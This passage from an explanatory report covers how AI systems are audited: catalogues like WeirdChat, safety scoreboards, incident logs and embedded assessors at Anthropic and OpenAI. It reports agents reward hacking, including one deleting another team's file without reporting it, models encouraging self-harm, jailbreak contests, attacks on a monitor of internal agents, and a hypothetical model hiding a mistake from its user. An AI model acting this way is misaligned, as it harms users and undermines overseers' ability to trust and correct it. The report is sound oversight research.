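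## Catalogues, scoreboards and incident logs

Transluce's mental health evaluation covered one subject and gave every model the same simulated users. Other auditors publish findings on many subjects at once. A catalogue collects failures found in a search, a scoreboard lists how models performed on a fixed set of tests, and an incident log records what AI systems have done outside any test. Only a scoreboard can be used to rank models, and doing so takes some care.

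### How Transluce built WeirdChat

In July 2026, six weeks before the mental health evaluation, Transluce released *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of strange and harmful replies from AI models. It sorts more than 175,000 transcripts into over 1,300 patterns of behaviour. Some patterns are fairly harmless, such as making up the user's name, or replying in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. Others are dangerous, such as encouraging self-harm.

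The replies came from six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Inkling, Nemotron 3 Ultra and two versions of Qwen3.6. Companies build products on models like these and may inherit their faults without knowing it. The catalogue doesn't cover ChatGPT or Claude. But a downloaded model doesn't change, so a reader who doubts an entry can send the same prompt to the same model years later. An auditor who tests through a company's API can't rely on the model staying the same, as Kirgis and colleagues discovered.

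The researchers first needed prompts that would trigger unusual behaviour, and they looked only at replies to a single message. One method was to generate many prompts and try them all, which requires only black-box access. The other used white-box access to alter prompts step by step towards the behaviour they were looking for.

A judge model then scored each reply by answering a list of yes-or-no questions. An automated search tends to exploit any gap in such a list, because a reply that the judge wrongly flags still counts as a success. For example, an early version of the self-harm criteria treated advice to put ice on the skin as harmful.

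Even a small error rate in the judge matters when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a search produces 100,000 replies, of which 10 are harmful, and the judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless replies. It would flag about 100 harmless replies along with the 10 harmful ones, so about ten out of eleven entries would be mistakes.

To repair the criteria, people read transcripts that the search had found and marked whether each one contained the behaviour. Where they disagreed with the judge, another AI model rewrote the criteria, and the team repeated this until the judge's labels consistently matched the human ones. This method is good at removing false alarms but less good at finding cases the judge missed, because people read only the transcripts the search had found. Missed cases do little harm to a catalogue, but they make an estimated rate too low.

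The judge was Gemma 4 31B, which was also one of the six models under test, so it may rate its own odd replies as normal. The human checks reduce this risk but probably don't eliminate it.

Next, the researchers grouped similar prompts into patterns and sent the prompts to the models many more times to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. Without this resampling, every entry would seem to produce its behaviour every time. Suppose a search tries 10,000 prompts once each, and each has a 1% chance of producing the behaviour. About 100 will produce it, so the rate for those prompts would appear to be 100%. Sending them again many times would show that it is about 1%. In WeirdChat, the rates range from 1% to nearly 100%.

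Finally, a judge model ranked the entries by how surprising or potentially dangerous they were, giving each an Elo score, the kind of rating chess players get from their wins and losses. The entries at the top aren't necessarily the most dangerous, because an entry can rank high for surprise alone. The reply in Russian, for example, is very surprising but hurts nobody.

### What a rate of one per cent means

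If a behaviour has probability p each time someone sends a prompt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs in 1% of responses, an auditor has about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once in ten tries, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300. An auditor who sends each prompt ten times will therefore usually miss it. If the behaviour occurs in one in 1,000 responses, the chance of seeing it in 300 tries is only 26%, and the auditor needs about 3,000 tries to reach 95%.

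An auditor who sees no failures in n tries can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/n. With one failure in 100 tries, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 0.2% to 5.4%, so the true rate could be about five times higher or lower than the observed 1%.

Each rate in WeirdChat applies only to the prompts in one pattern. The number of bad replies users see also depends on how often the subject comes up, as with CCDH's questions. A pattern that fails every time but comes up ten times a day produces ten bad replies a day, while one that fails 1% of the time but comes up 100,000 times a day produces 1,000. Transluce has no record of how often people send these prompts to the six models, and no company could supply a complete one because anyone can run an open-weight model privately.

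The catalogue can't rank the six models either, because the number of failures found depends on how much someone searched. If two models each fail on 1% of prompts, a researcher who tries 5,000 prompts on one and 20,000 on the other will find about 50 failures in the first and 200 in the second. Dividing by the number of prompts would correct for this in a simple search, but not in the white-box method, which keeps changing a prompt to make failure more likely. The number of patterns also depends on how similar two prompts must be to count as the same pattern.

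Comparing models on the published prompts would favour a new model, because each prompt is in the catalogue only because some other model failed on it. If a developer found that its own model failed on far fewer of the prompts that Qwen had failed on, it would have learned very little, since Qwen might do just as well on prompts chosen because the developer's model failed on them. A fair comparison needs prompts chosen without checking whether any of the compared models fail on them.

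### Gray Swan's promise to publish every result

A scoreboard avoids this problem because its makers set the tests before the models arrive. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the Pittsburgh AI security company Gray Swan, has 17 tests and reports on 78 models. The tests cover risks including help with chemical and biological weapons, flattery and manipulative design. The company's researchers write the tests, run them on each new release and promise to "publish every result".

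That promise is valuable because it prevents the auditor from publishing only the worst result or only the best. Regular testing also shows change over time. Concordia AI launched a similar tracker in 2025 with *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, which argued that one-off outside tests can't show such change and that developers' own assessments follow no common standard.

But "every result" means every result Gray Swan has, and it has far more for some models than for others:

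| Model | Results listed | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 9 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8 | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Lower scores are better in the last three columns. The reports on Astra and Neon are dated one day apart, yet one lists twice as many results as the other. Only 20 models have a reward hacking score, compared with 54 for each of the weapons tests. These differences may have ordinary explanations, such as cost or a test that suits only some models. Readers can at least see the gaps here, whereas a newspaper's readers never learn about the tests it left out.

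Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that they stay out of training data. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), an earlier scoreboard at Stanford, tested 24 models on five public sets of questions, so anyone can repeat the test. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues chose public questions because they were worried about opaque testing. The UK's AI safety institute, for example, had recently published results for five models without naming them.

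When an audit keeps its test questions private, readers can't see disagreements about what counts as failure. Reward hacking means finding a shortcut that gets a good score without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario where an AI agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file another team was using and finished without filing a report. Some people would call this cheating and others carelessness. Without reading all the scenarios, an outsider can't work out how the scores would change under a narrower definition of reward hacking.

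Developers whose models run only on their own servers can also see the questions, because Gray Swan has to send them there to run the test. If Gray Swan published a few old questions each time it replaced them, readers could judge their quality without spoiling the current test.

### From 17 tests to one headline

The reward hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, according to Faisal, and Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times. The published score is the average over the 25 scenarios. A model that never cheated in 24 of them and cheated in a fifth of its runs in the other would score:

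20% / 25 = 0.8%

GPT-6.2 Astra received that score. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%, and the difference could come from a few runs of a single scenario, so it isn't a sound basis for choosing between them. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%. A few runs of one scenario can't explain that gap, because a model must cheat in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios to reach that average.

Faisal reports that the seven best scores all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, also compared companies in the headline, followed by the question "The end of reward hacking?" Company is a poor basis for comparison because models from the same company can score very differently. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, so a customer needs to know which Google model is on offer. A low score on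 25 scenarios is also weak evidence that a model won't cheat in some other way.

Both headlines came from one of 17 tests. Gray Swan had published the rest, but a reporter still has to choose what to cover, and a gap between 0.8% and 62.8% makes an easier story than a list of small differences. Publishing every result therefore doesn't end selective reporting, but it lets a sceptical reader check what the reporter left out.

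The weapons scores are also easy to misread because they give the chance that a safeguard breaks within one attempt, and a determined attacker will make many. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, 50 attempts would break GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards 51% of the time, compared with 1.4% for a single attempt. Gemini 4 Neon's would break 95% of the time over 50 attempts, so Astra would still be safer.

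Attempts aren't really independent, though, as Gray Swan's own figures show. The company runs public contests in which people try to make AI models break their rules, and it uses the attacks in its tests. In one contest in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. If every message had had an independent 2.8% chance, someone who sent 100 would have had a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. The contestants sent more than 1,200 each on average, yet only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, succeeded at all. Some probably gave up early, but skill must also vary a great deal. The rate per attempt is therefore an average across contestants, and an expert could do far better.

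The pool of attackers can also change between contests. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models. Attacking agents takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot did in 2024, when the contest's best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. A lower success rate in a later contest could therefore mean that the models became safer or that the best attackers stopped taking part.

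### One score for safety

In the same week as Faisal's story, the model-testing company Artificial Analysis released the Safety Index, a scoreboard with a single number for each model, in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines four public tests with one of the company's own. The tests include harmful requests, which a model should refuse, and harmless requests on similar subjects, which it should answer. If only refusals counted, a model that refused everything would come first.

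The index is a weighted average in which refusing harmful requests counts for more than answering harmless ones. Suppose refusals get 70% of the weight. Model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 88% and answers 94%. Their scores are:

A: (0.70 × 98) + (0.30 × 70) = 89.6

B: (0.70 × 88) + (0.30 × 94) = 89.8

The scores are almost the same, but B answers six times as many harmful requests, and A refuses five times as many harmless ones. The maker of a children's app would probably want A, and a company training security staff might prefer B. Artificial Analysis charts the refusal rate separately, and a buyer should look at that rate before the total score.

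The single number makes it easier for a buyer to compare 56 models. To produce it, the publisher also has to state how much each kind of failure matters relative to the others, which readers of Gray Swan's separate results have to decide for themselves. But the weights are a judgement, and publishers revise them. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed a different composite, its Decision Index, by cutting the weight of three tests and dropping a fourth on which most models already did very well. It also raised the share of private data from 25% to 45% to guard against gaming. The changes are sensible, but a model's old and new scores don't measure the same thing. The top three models in the new version are within one point of each other, so slightly different weights could easily reorder them.

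The Safety Index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons or the abuse of children. Artificial Analysis left out bias and manipulation because the right answer is a matter of judgement, and privacy because it depends heavily on context. This makes the scoring easier to defend, but the tests cover less than the index's name implies. The index doesn't test for reward hacking, so a model could rank first and still cheat on most of its tasks.

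The test is also harder for open-weight models. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' APIs, where they may have added filters, but runs open-weight models without any safety filters. It reasons that someone with bad intentions can download an open model and leave the filters off. That is the right comparison for a government worried about misuse, but it is less useful for companies that would run the open model behind a good filter, which the index is also supposed to help.

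A top score may mean only that other models are worse. The industry group MLCommons warned of this in *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, its notes to an early version of another safety scoreboard. Good grades there meant a risk as low as, or lower than, that of a reference set of available models, not an absence of risk. A chatbot could therefore earn a better grade without improving if the reference models got worse. MLCommons also listed errors by its judge model and the choice of prompts as sources of "substantial uncertainty", a more candid disclosure than most scoreboards include.

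### The scorekeepers' other business

Gray Swan makes money from some of the companies it scores. Kahn reports that it helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release, and that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for its autumn contest. Developers prefer to cite good results, and on its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, Gray Swan offers them findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card", the document that describes a model to the public.

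The published scores don't suggest that Gray Swan simply favours its clients. OpenAI and Anthropic, both clients, did best on reward hacking, but Google DeepMind is also a client, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash did terribly. Clients might also score well without favouritism if Gray Swan's private testing helps them fix their models. A rival that hadn't paid for that testing could still fairly complain that the published evaluation resembled it.

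Gray Swan may have a more direct interest in one result. The tracker's 2 December update added scores for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", which appears to include Gray Swan's own technology. The ordinary model had been the easiest to break in the November contest. A large improvement might be real and useful to customers, but it would also advertise Gray Swan, so someone outside the company should run that test.

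Artificial Analysis developed the list of risks behind its index with Nvidia and Microsoft, and with support from about two dozen other organisations. The index started with the harms that its industry partners said concerned them most. These partners probably know what business customers worry about, but several of them, including Nvidia and Microsoft, build models that the index could rank, and others sell protection against the failures it measures. A group of teachers or patients might have started with flattery or manipulation, which the index leaves for later.

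Gray Swan is one of the supporters, and its tracker sorts general risks into the same five areas under nearly the same names. Agreement between the two scoreboards is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between scoreboards from groups that had never worked together. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported wider doubts about the independence of outside evaluators and the state of their science.

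### Transluce's incident log

Testers prompted all the behavior recorded in WeirdChat and on the scoreboards. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* logs what AI agents did on the public internet without prompting from Transluce. Its five entries, from September and October 2026, concern agents that used websites in unexpected or unwanted ways. Such a record has an advantage over undercover work because a company can't dismiss it as an artificial test.

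Transluce's rule is to publish "notable" instances, which keeps the log short enough to read. But what staff judge notable depends on what they have already seen, and an odd behaviour may no longer qualify the hundredth time an agent does it. If no entries appeared for two months, agents might be behaving better, or staff might have stopped finding the same behaviour notable. Readers also cannot calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many agents were active or how much of their activity left a public trace.

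A stricter rule has its own problems. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects complaints about AI agents from public posts. An AI classifier labels each complaint, and the site counts the 3,607 labelled with a confidence of at least 0.9. Anyone could apply the same rule and get a similar list. But the confidence score measures how sure the classifier is of its label, not whether the event happened, so a complaint from a user who misunderstood what an agent did could still score 0.99. The site describes its entries as "Reports, not verified events". It also rates 79% of the incidents negligible or minor and 3.4% severe, which is milder than its title suggests.

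Transluce expresses uncertainty in words, whereas the other site uses a number. It describes one entry as "potential" new behaviour and a "possible" task, and reports in another that agents "appear" to have done something. This caution is welcome, but without a defined scale a reader can't tell whether "possible" is meant to be weaker than "appear". In one entry, Transluce also hedges a claim in the summary but states it as fact in the headline. Three or four fixed levels, each with a short definition, would be harder for a reporter to drop.

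Two of the five entries carry the note "Model and operator unknown". These entries aren't audits in Birhane and colleagues' sense, because they have no specific target to hold to a standard. Transluce can warn the owners of an affected website, but it can't offer a right of reply to an operator it hasn't identified, and nobody can reproduce the behaviour without knowing which model produced it. Another entry names several models, but the company that built a model may have had no part in running the agent.

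Both entries with unknown operators are among the three that Transluce labels "Volunteer blog". The label separates volunteers' work from the staff's two investigations, and it lets Transluce publish early leads that others might complete. However, readers can't tell from the label how thoroughly the staff checked a post. Transluce's website lists all five entries together, so a hurried reporter could easily write "Transluce found" about something a volunteer had only suggested.

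## Auditors working inside AI companies

Embedded assessors work inside an AI company for a time and get evidence that outsiders never see, such as unreleased models, training records and interviews with staff. But they first have to agree with the company on what they may publish. They therefore have less freedom than Transluce, which didn't need any company's permission to build WeirdChat or its incident log.

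Anthropic and OpenAI made such agreements in autumn 2026. The assessors examine deployed systems, models that the companies use internally, and the companies' own safety tests.

### The negotiations over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence" a few days later, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Both companies' chief executives also offered employee-like access. Outside experts responded with a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for the work, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

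On 13 October, however, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the private talks. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators who had worked on their premises would take secrets to a rival. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

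Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on from that demand. Anthropic replied that the account did not describe all of its work, because evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It does insist on approving reports from firms it has not worked with before, until they know its models better. OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

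Anthropic's reply confirms part of the story, since the right to approve a report includes the right to block it. Its concern that a newcomer may well misread a result is sensible, but it could address that by sending corrections. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions.

The fear of leaks is reasonable too. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests the most capable AI models, disclosed two security incidents in August. Attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

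A trade secret may also be the best evidence of a risk. For instance, the most convincing evidence that AI is speeding up a company's research may be a description of how the company uses AI in that research, which its rivals would want to see. A person who knew of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

### METR's access at Anthropic

On 15 October, two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had started to give METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it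 can require narrow redactions of sensitive material.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two of them, SecureBio and Accenture, and mentions early talks with others, including the AI platform Hugging Face. A report by an "independent evaluator" at Anthropic therefore may not have been produced with the access and publishing rights that METR has.

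When Anthropic made the announcement, METR had already spent nine weeks assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse data.

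METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of a public index that combines many capability tests. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to such tests than other companies' models.

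### What Anthropic removed

The public can follow this calculation but not most of the reasoning around it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

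The redactions are extensive for a company that had promised to keep them narrow. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which covers nearly everything an embedded assessor learns. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the loss more serious, because another expert who saw the evidence might reasonably reach a different conclusion.

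METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It used these rights to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can't check the hidden evidence, but the table shows them which parts of the argument depend on trusting METR.

Auditors were also able to publish unfavourable findings. In its public report that August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two differed. Anthropic's private estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly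 two" would have told readers more. The public wording was accurate, but only someone with inside access could have discovered that it made Anthropic sound more certain than it was that the figure was below 2.

METR published this assessment on 5 November alongside its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. In May, before the embedded work began, METR (2026) had been more critical of an earlier Anthropic report, saying that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought was of little use for judging the overall risk.

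These examples are decent evidence that Anthropic doesn't use redactions to remove criticism, but they can't show whether the criticism would have been stronger with the evidence attached. Earlier, METR (2025) also vouched for Anthropic's redactions after reading an unredacted report. It judged that the cuts to the public version were justified on balance and accurately marked. This gives readers some reassurance, since an outsider had seen the redacted text.

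### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the plans at length, and together with Transluce's announcement they give this picture:

| Assessor | What it examines | What it plans to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports |
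| METR | Bad behaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | The results of its assessments |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | One report on the pilot |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings as the work progresses |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it try things and rewarding good results, so it can also teach the model to cheat. OpenAI chose which run METR would examine, but it chose the largest, which is a natural choice and unlikely to be the most flattering. METR may set its own priorities within that run.

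Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to test four claims that OpenAI would presumably like to be true: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Claims that something has not happened are hard to prove even with inside access. If Apollo checked 30,000 randomly chosen internal sessions and found no attempt at subversion, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 10,000. If OpenAI's staff and agents ran a million sessions a day, that would allow up to 100 attempts daily.

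Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz also relays a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. That makes OpenAI's rules on conflicts of interest important. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, as well as secure on-site work, disputes, conversations with employees and time to address a finding before publication. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions, for people who leave a company to audit it and auditors who want to join one.

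Critics noticed that the pilots offered less than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short. Transluce agrees about the access, saying that the access in its own pilot "is not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the pilots as meeting its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He still welcomed the pilots, because nobody was forcing OpenAI to act and it had picked credible partners.

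### What employees may tell an assessor

Staff can tell an assessor about problems that no one wrote down. But Apollo can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks, Apollo should look for confirmation, since the engineer may be mistaken. If the system's logs show the gap, Apollo can report it without OpenAI's help. If nobody kept the logs, OpenAI decides whether the public hears about the gap, although Apollo can still disclose that the company declined to attest to something.

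The rule also assumes that employees will speak freely. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, about five weeks before it announced the pilots. As the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job.

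OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can object to how an employee shared information with an evaluator while approving of the evaluation. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the messages. The three also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had chilled open disagreement about safety. Whichever side was right, an employee who has watched the dispute may now check with a manager before answering an assessor's question.

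### Following one finding at Transluce

Transluce's pilot was due to start in early December 2026 and last six weeks. Transluce has published the terms in enough detail to show how a hypothetical finding would be handled.

Suppose that in the second week a researcher reads 2,000 transcripts from one of OpenAI's deception tests and decides that the model misled its user in 40 of them. OpenAI's test had flagged only 10 of those 40, or 25%. The researcher may have spotted the other 30 by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, where it planned to hide a mistake. OpenAI is giving Transluce the raw chains of thought for a handful of models.

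The researcher then wants to know whether OpenAI's other tests have the same weakness. OpenAI has chosen which tests Transluce can see and can refuse requests for more, but Transluce will publicly report what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected Transluce's conclusions. This reporting helps only with tests that Transluce knows about.

Whether Transluce can publish this finding depends on which model produced the transcripts. At least one of the models is for internal use only, and Transluce can't publish results about such models. If the 40 deceptive replies came from an internal model, the public won't see the finding. Transluce could repeat the test on a released model and publish that result, but the released model might deceive less often or more clumsily. OpenAI's test could then catch 60% of the cases, and readers would see a more reassuring figure than the one that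 worried the researcher.

If the transcripts came from a released model, Transluce can write up the finding. It has editorial control, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. That could include the test questions, the transcripts and perhaps the counts. Transluce might write in its draft that the test caught 10 of 40 deceptive replies, and give examples, but publish only that the test missed most of the deception.

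Both versions would be true. The counts would let a reader work out that the test's real success rate was probably between 14% and 40%, instead of knowing only that it was below half. Without the examples, the reader couldn't judge whether the 40 replies were serious lies or polite exaggerations.

Transluce can dispute a redaction with its contact at OpenAI, and then with the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or it can go directly to the committee. The committee will receive the full, unredacted findings, so somebody with authority over the company would see the 10 out of 40 even if the public didn't. Brundage and colleagues also recommend giving a full report to the board, and sometimes to a regulator, and a shorter one to everyone else. This arrangement works only if the committee acts on what it reads, and the public may have no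 way of knowing whether it did.

OpenAI pays for computing and provides the workspace, but it doesn't pay Transluce or its staff. It can reject people Transluce sends on grounds of security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. These are ordinary grounds, but OpenAI could also use them to exclude a critic. The two organizations intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, which gives OpenAI a reason to behave well during the pilot but also gives Transluce a reason to avoid offending OpenAI.

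### Vetoes, redactions and delays

A company can limit a report in several ways, and they do very different things to the public record:

| Power | What the company can remove | What readers can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | The whole report, including its conclusion | Possibly nothing, not even that a report existed |
| Redaction | Evidence, figures and methods | The conclusion, and where evidence is missing if the assessor may say so |
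| Delay | Nothing permanently | Everything, but perhaps too late to use it |

A company's veto over publication does the most damage because, besides hiding some reports, it makes the published ones misleading about the overall results. If auditors wrote ten favourable and ten unfavourable reports and the company blocked five of the unfavourable ones, readers would think that two thirds of the assessments had gone well, when only half had.

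A contract that gives the company no veto can still block some findings as a veto would. Transluce has editorial control of its report at OpenAI, but it can't publish results about internal-only models. This matters because companies use their newest models internally before anyone outside can test them. Transluce disclosed the ban in advance, so readers at least know that the report will have this gap.

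It also matters whether a company must approve information for release or ask for its removal. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an earlier exercise with several companies, METR could disclose only the non-public information that the participants approved. In the newer arrangement at Anthropic, the company must identify what it wants removed. It can still withhold just as much, but METR can disclose that it did so.

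Delay is the easiest of the three to defend. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR published an account of the exercise on 22 October. Describing such weaknesses before OpenAI could repair them would have helped anyone who wanted to evade the monitor. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI had already listed time to fix findings among its principles for assessors.

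The same wait would make other findings useless. The midterm study of chatbots' voting advice appeared eight days before the election, so a two-week delay would have meant publishing its warning after the vote. Models also change quickly. If a company replaced its main model every two months, a report held for 90 days would describe a product that most people had stopped using. A sensible limit would depend on whether publication would be dangerous or only embarrassing, and would have an end date that the company can't keep postponing.

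By early December 2026, METR's work at Anthropic was the only one of the new embedded arrangements that had produced published results. None of OpenAI's four pilots seems to have produced any, which is unsurprising because Transluce was just starting and Apollo had agreed to a four-month pilot. METR's October exercise at OpenAI came before the pilots.

### Outside results in companies' own reports

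Before these arrangements, readers often learned about an outside evaluation from the company that had allowed it. Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, risks and tests. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit surveying AI companies, that it had given outside groups such as METR and Apollo early versions of its o3 model. OpenAI reported the groups' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", and it decided what was relevant.

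*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, treats this as an industry-wide problem. Developers grant inside access through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what gets published. Readers usually can't tell what conditions an evaluator ran a test under, or whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce co-wrote the paper; they have first-hand knowledge of these contracts but would also gain from more auditing.

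Inconsistent reporting makes system cards hard to compare. Two companies might each let five outside groups test a new model, and in both cases two groups might find a serious fault. If one company summarised all five results and the other summarised only the three good ones, the more open company's model would look less safe, even if every sentence in the other company's card were accurate.

Evaluators can avoid this by publishing their own findings. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release and published its own summaries of the tests in June and September 2026, respectively. Anyone can compare such a summary with the developer's system card and look for results that appear in only one of them.

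## Rules on publication and independence

Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated publication terms with their embedded assessors and kept the right to redact confidential material. A law can make publication compulsory for a whole class of audits, which New York City tried with hiring software. Auditors can also agree on rules among themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, tried this with a voluntary standard called AEF-1.

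### The calculation in Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

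For a tool that picks candidates, the auditor works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool advances, and compares it with the rate of the most successful group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

Suppose 1,000 men and 800 women apply for jobs at a bank, and its software advances 300 of the men (30%) and 216 of the women (27%). The impact ratio for women is 27/30, or 0.90. The auditor also calculates impact ratios for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex, but the law doesn't require any test for age or disability.

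US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 does not require a ratio of at least 0.8, so the bank could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, although it might face a claim under other discrimination laws.

Some tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, half of each group scores above the median, and the employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants. The published ratio would be 1.0, but if 8% of the men and 2% of the women got interviews, the ratio of interview rates would be 0.25.

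### Who hires the auditor and who decides on coverage

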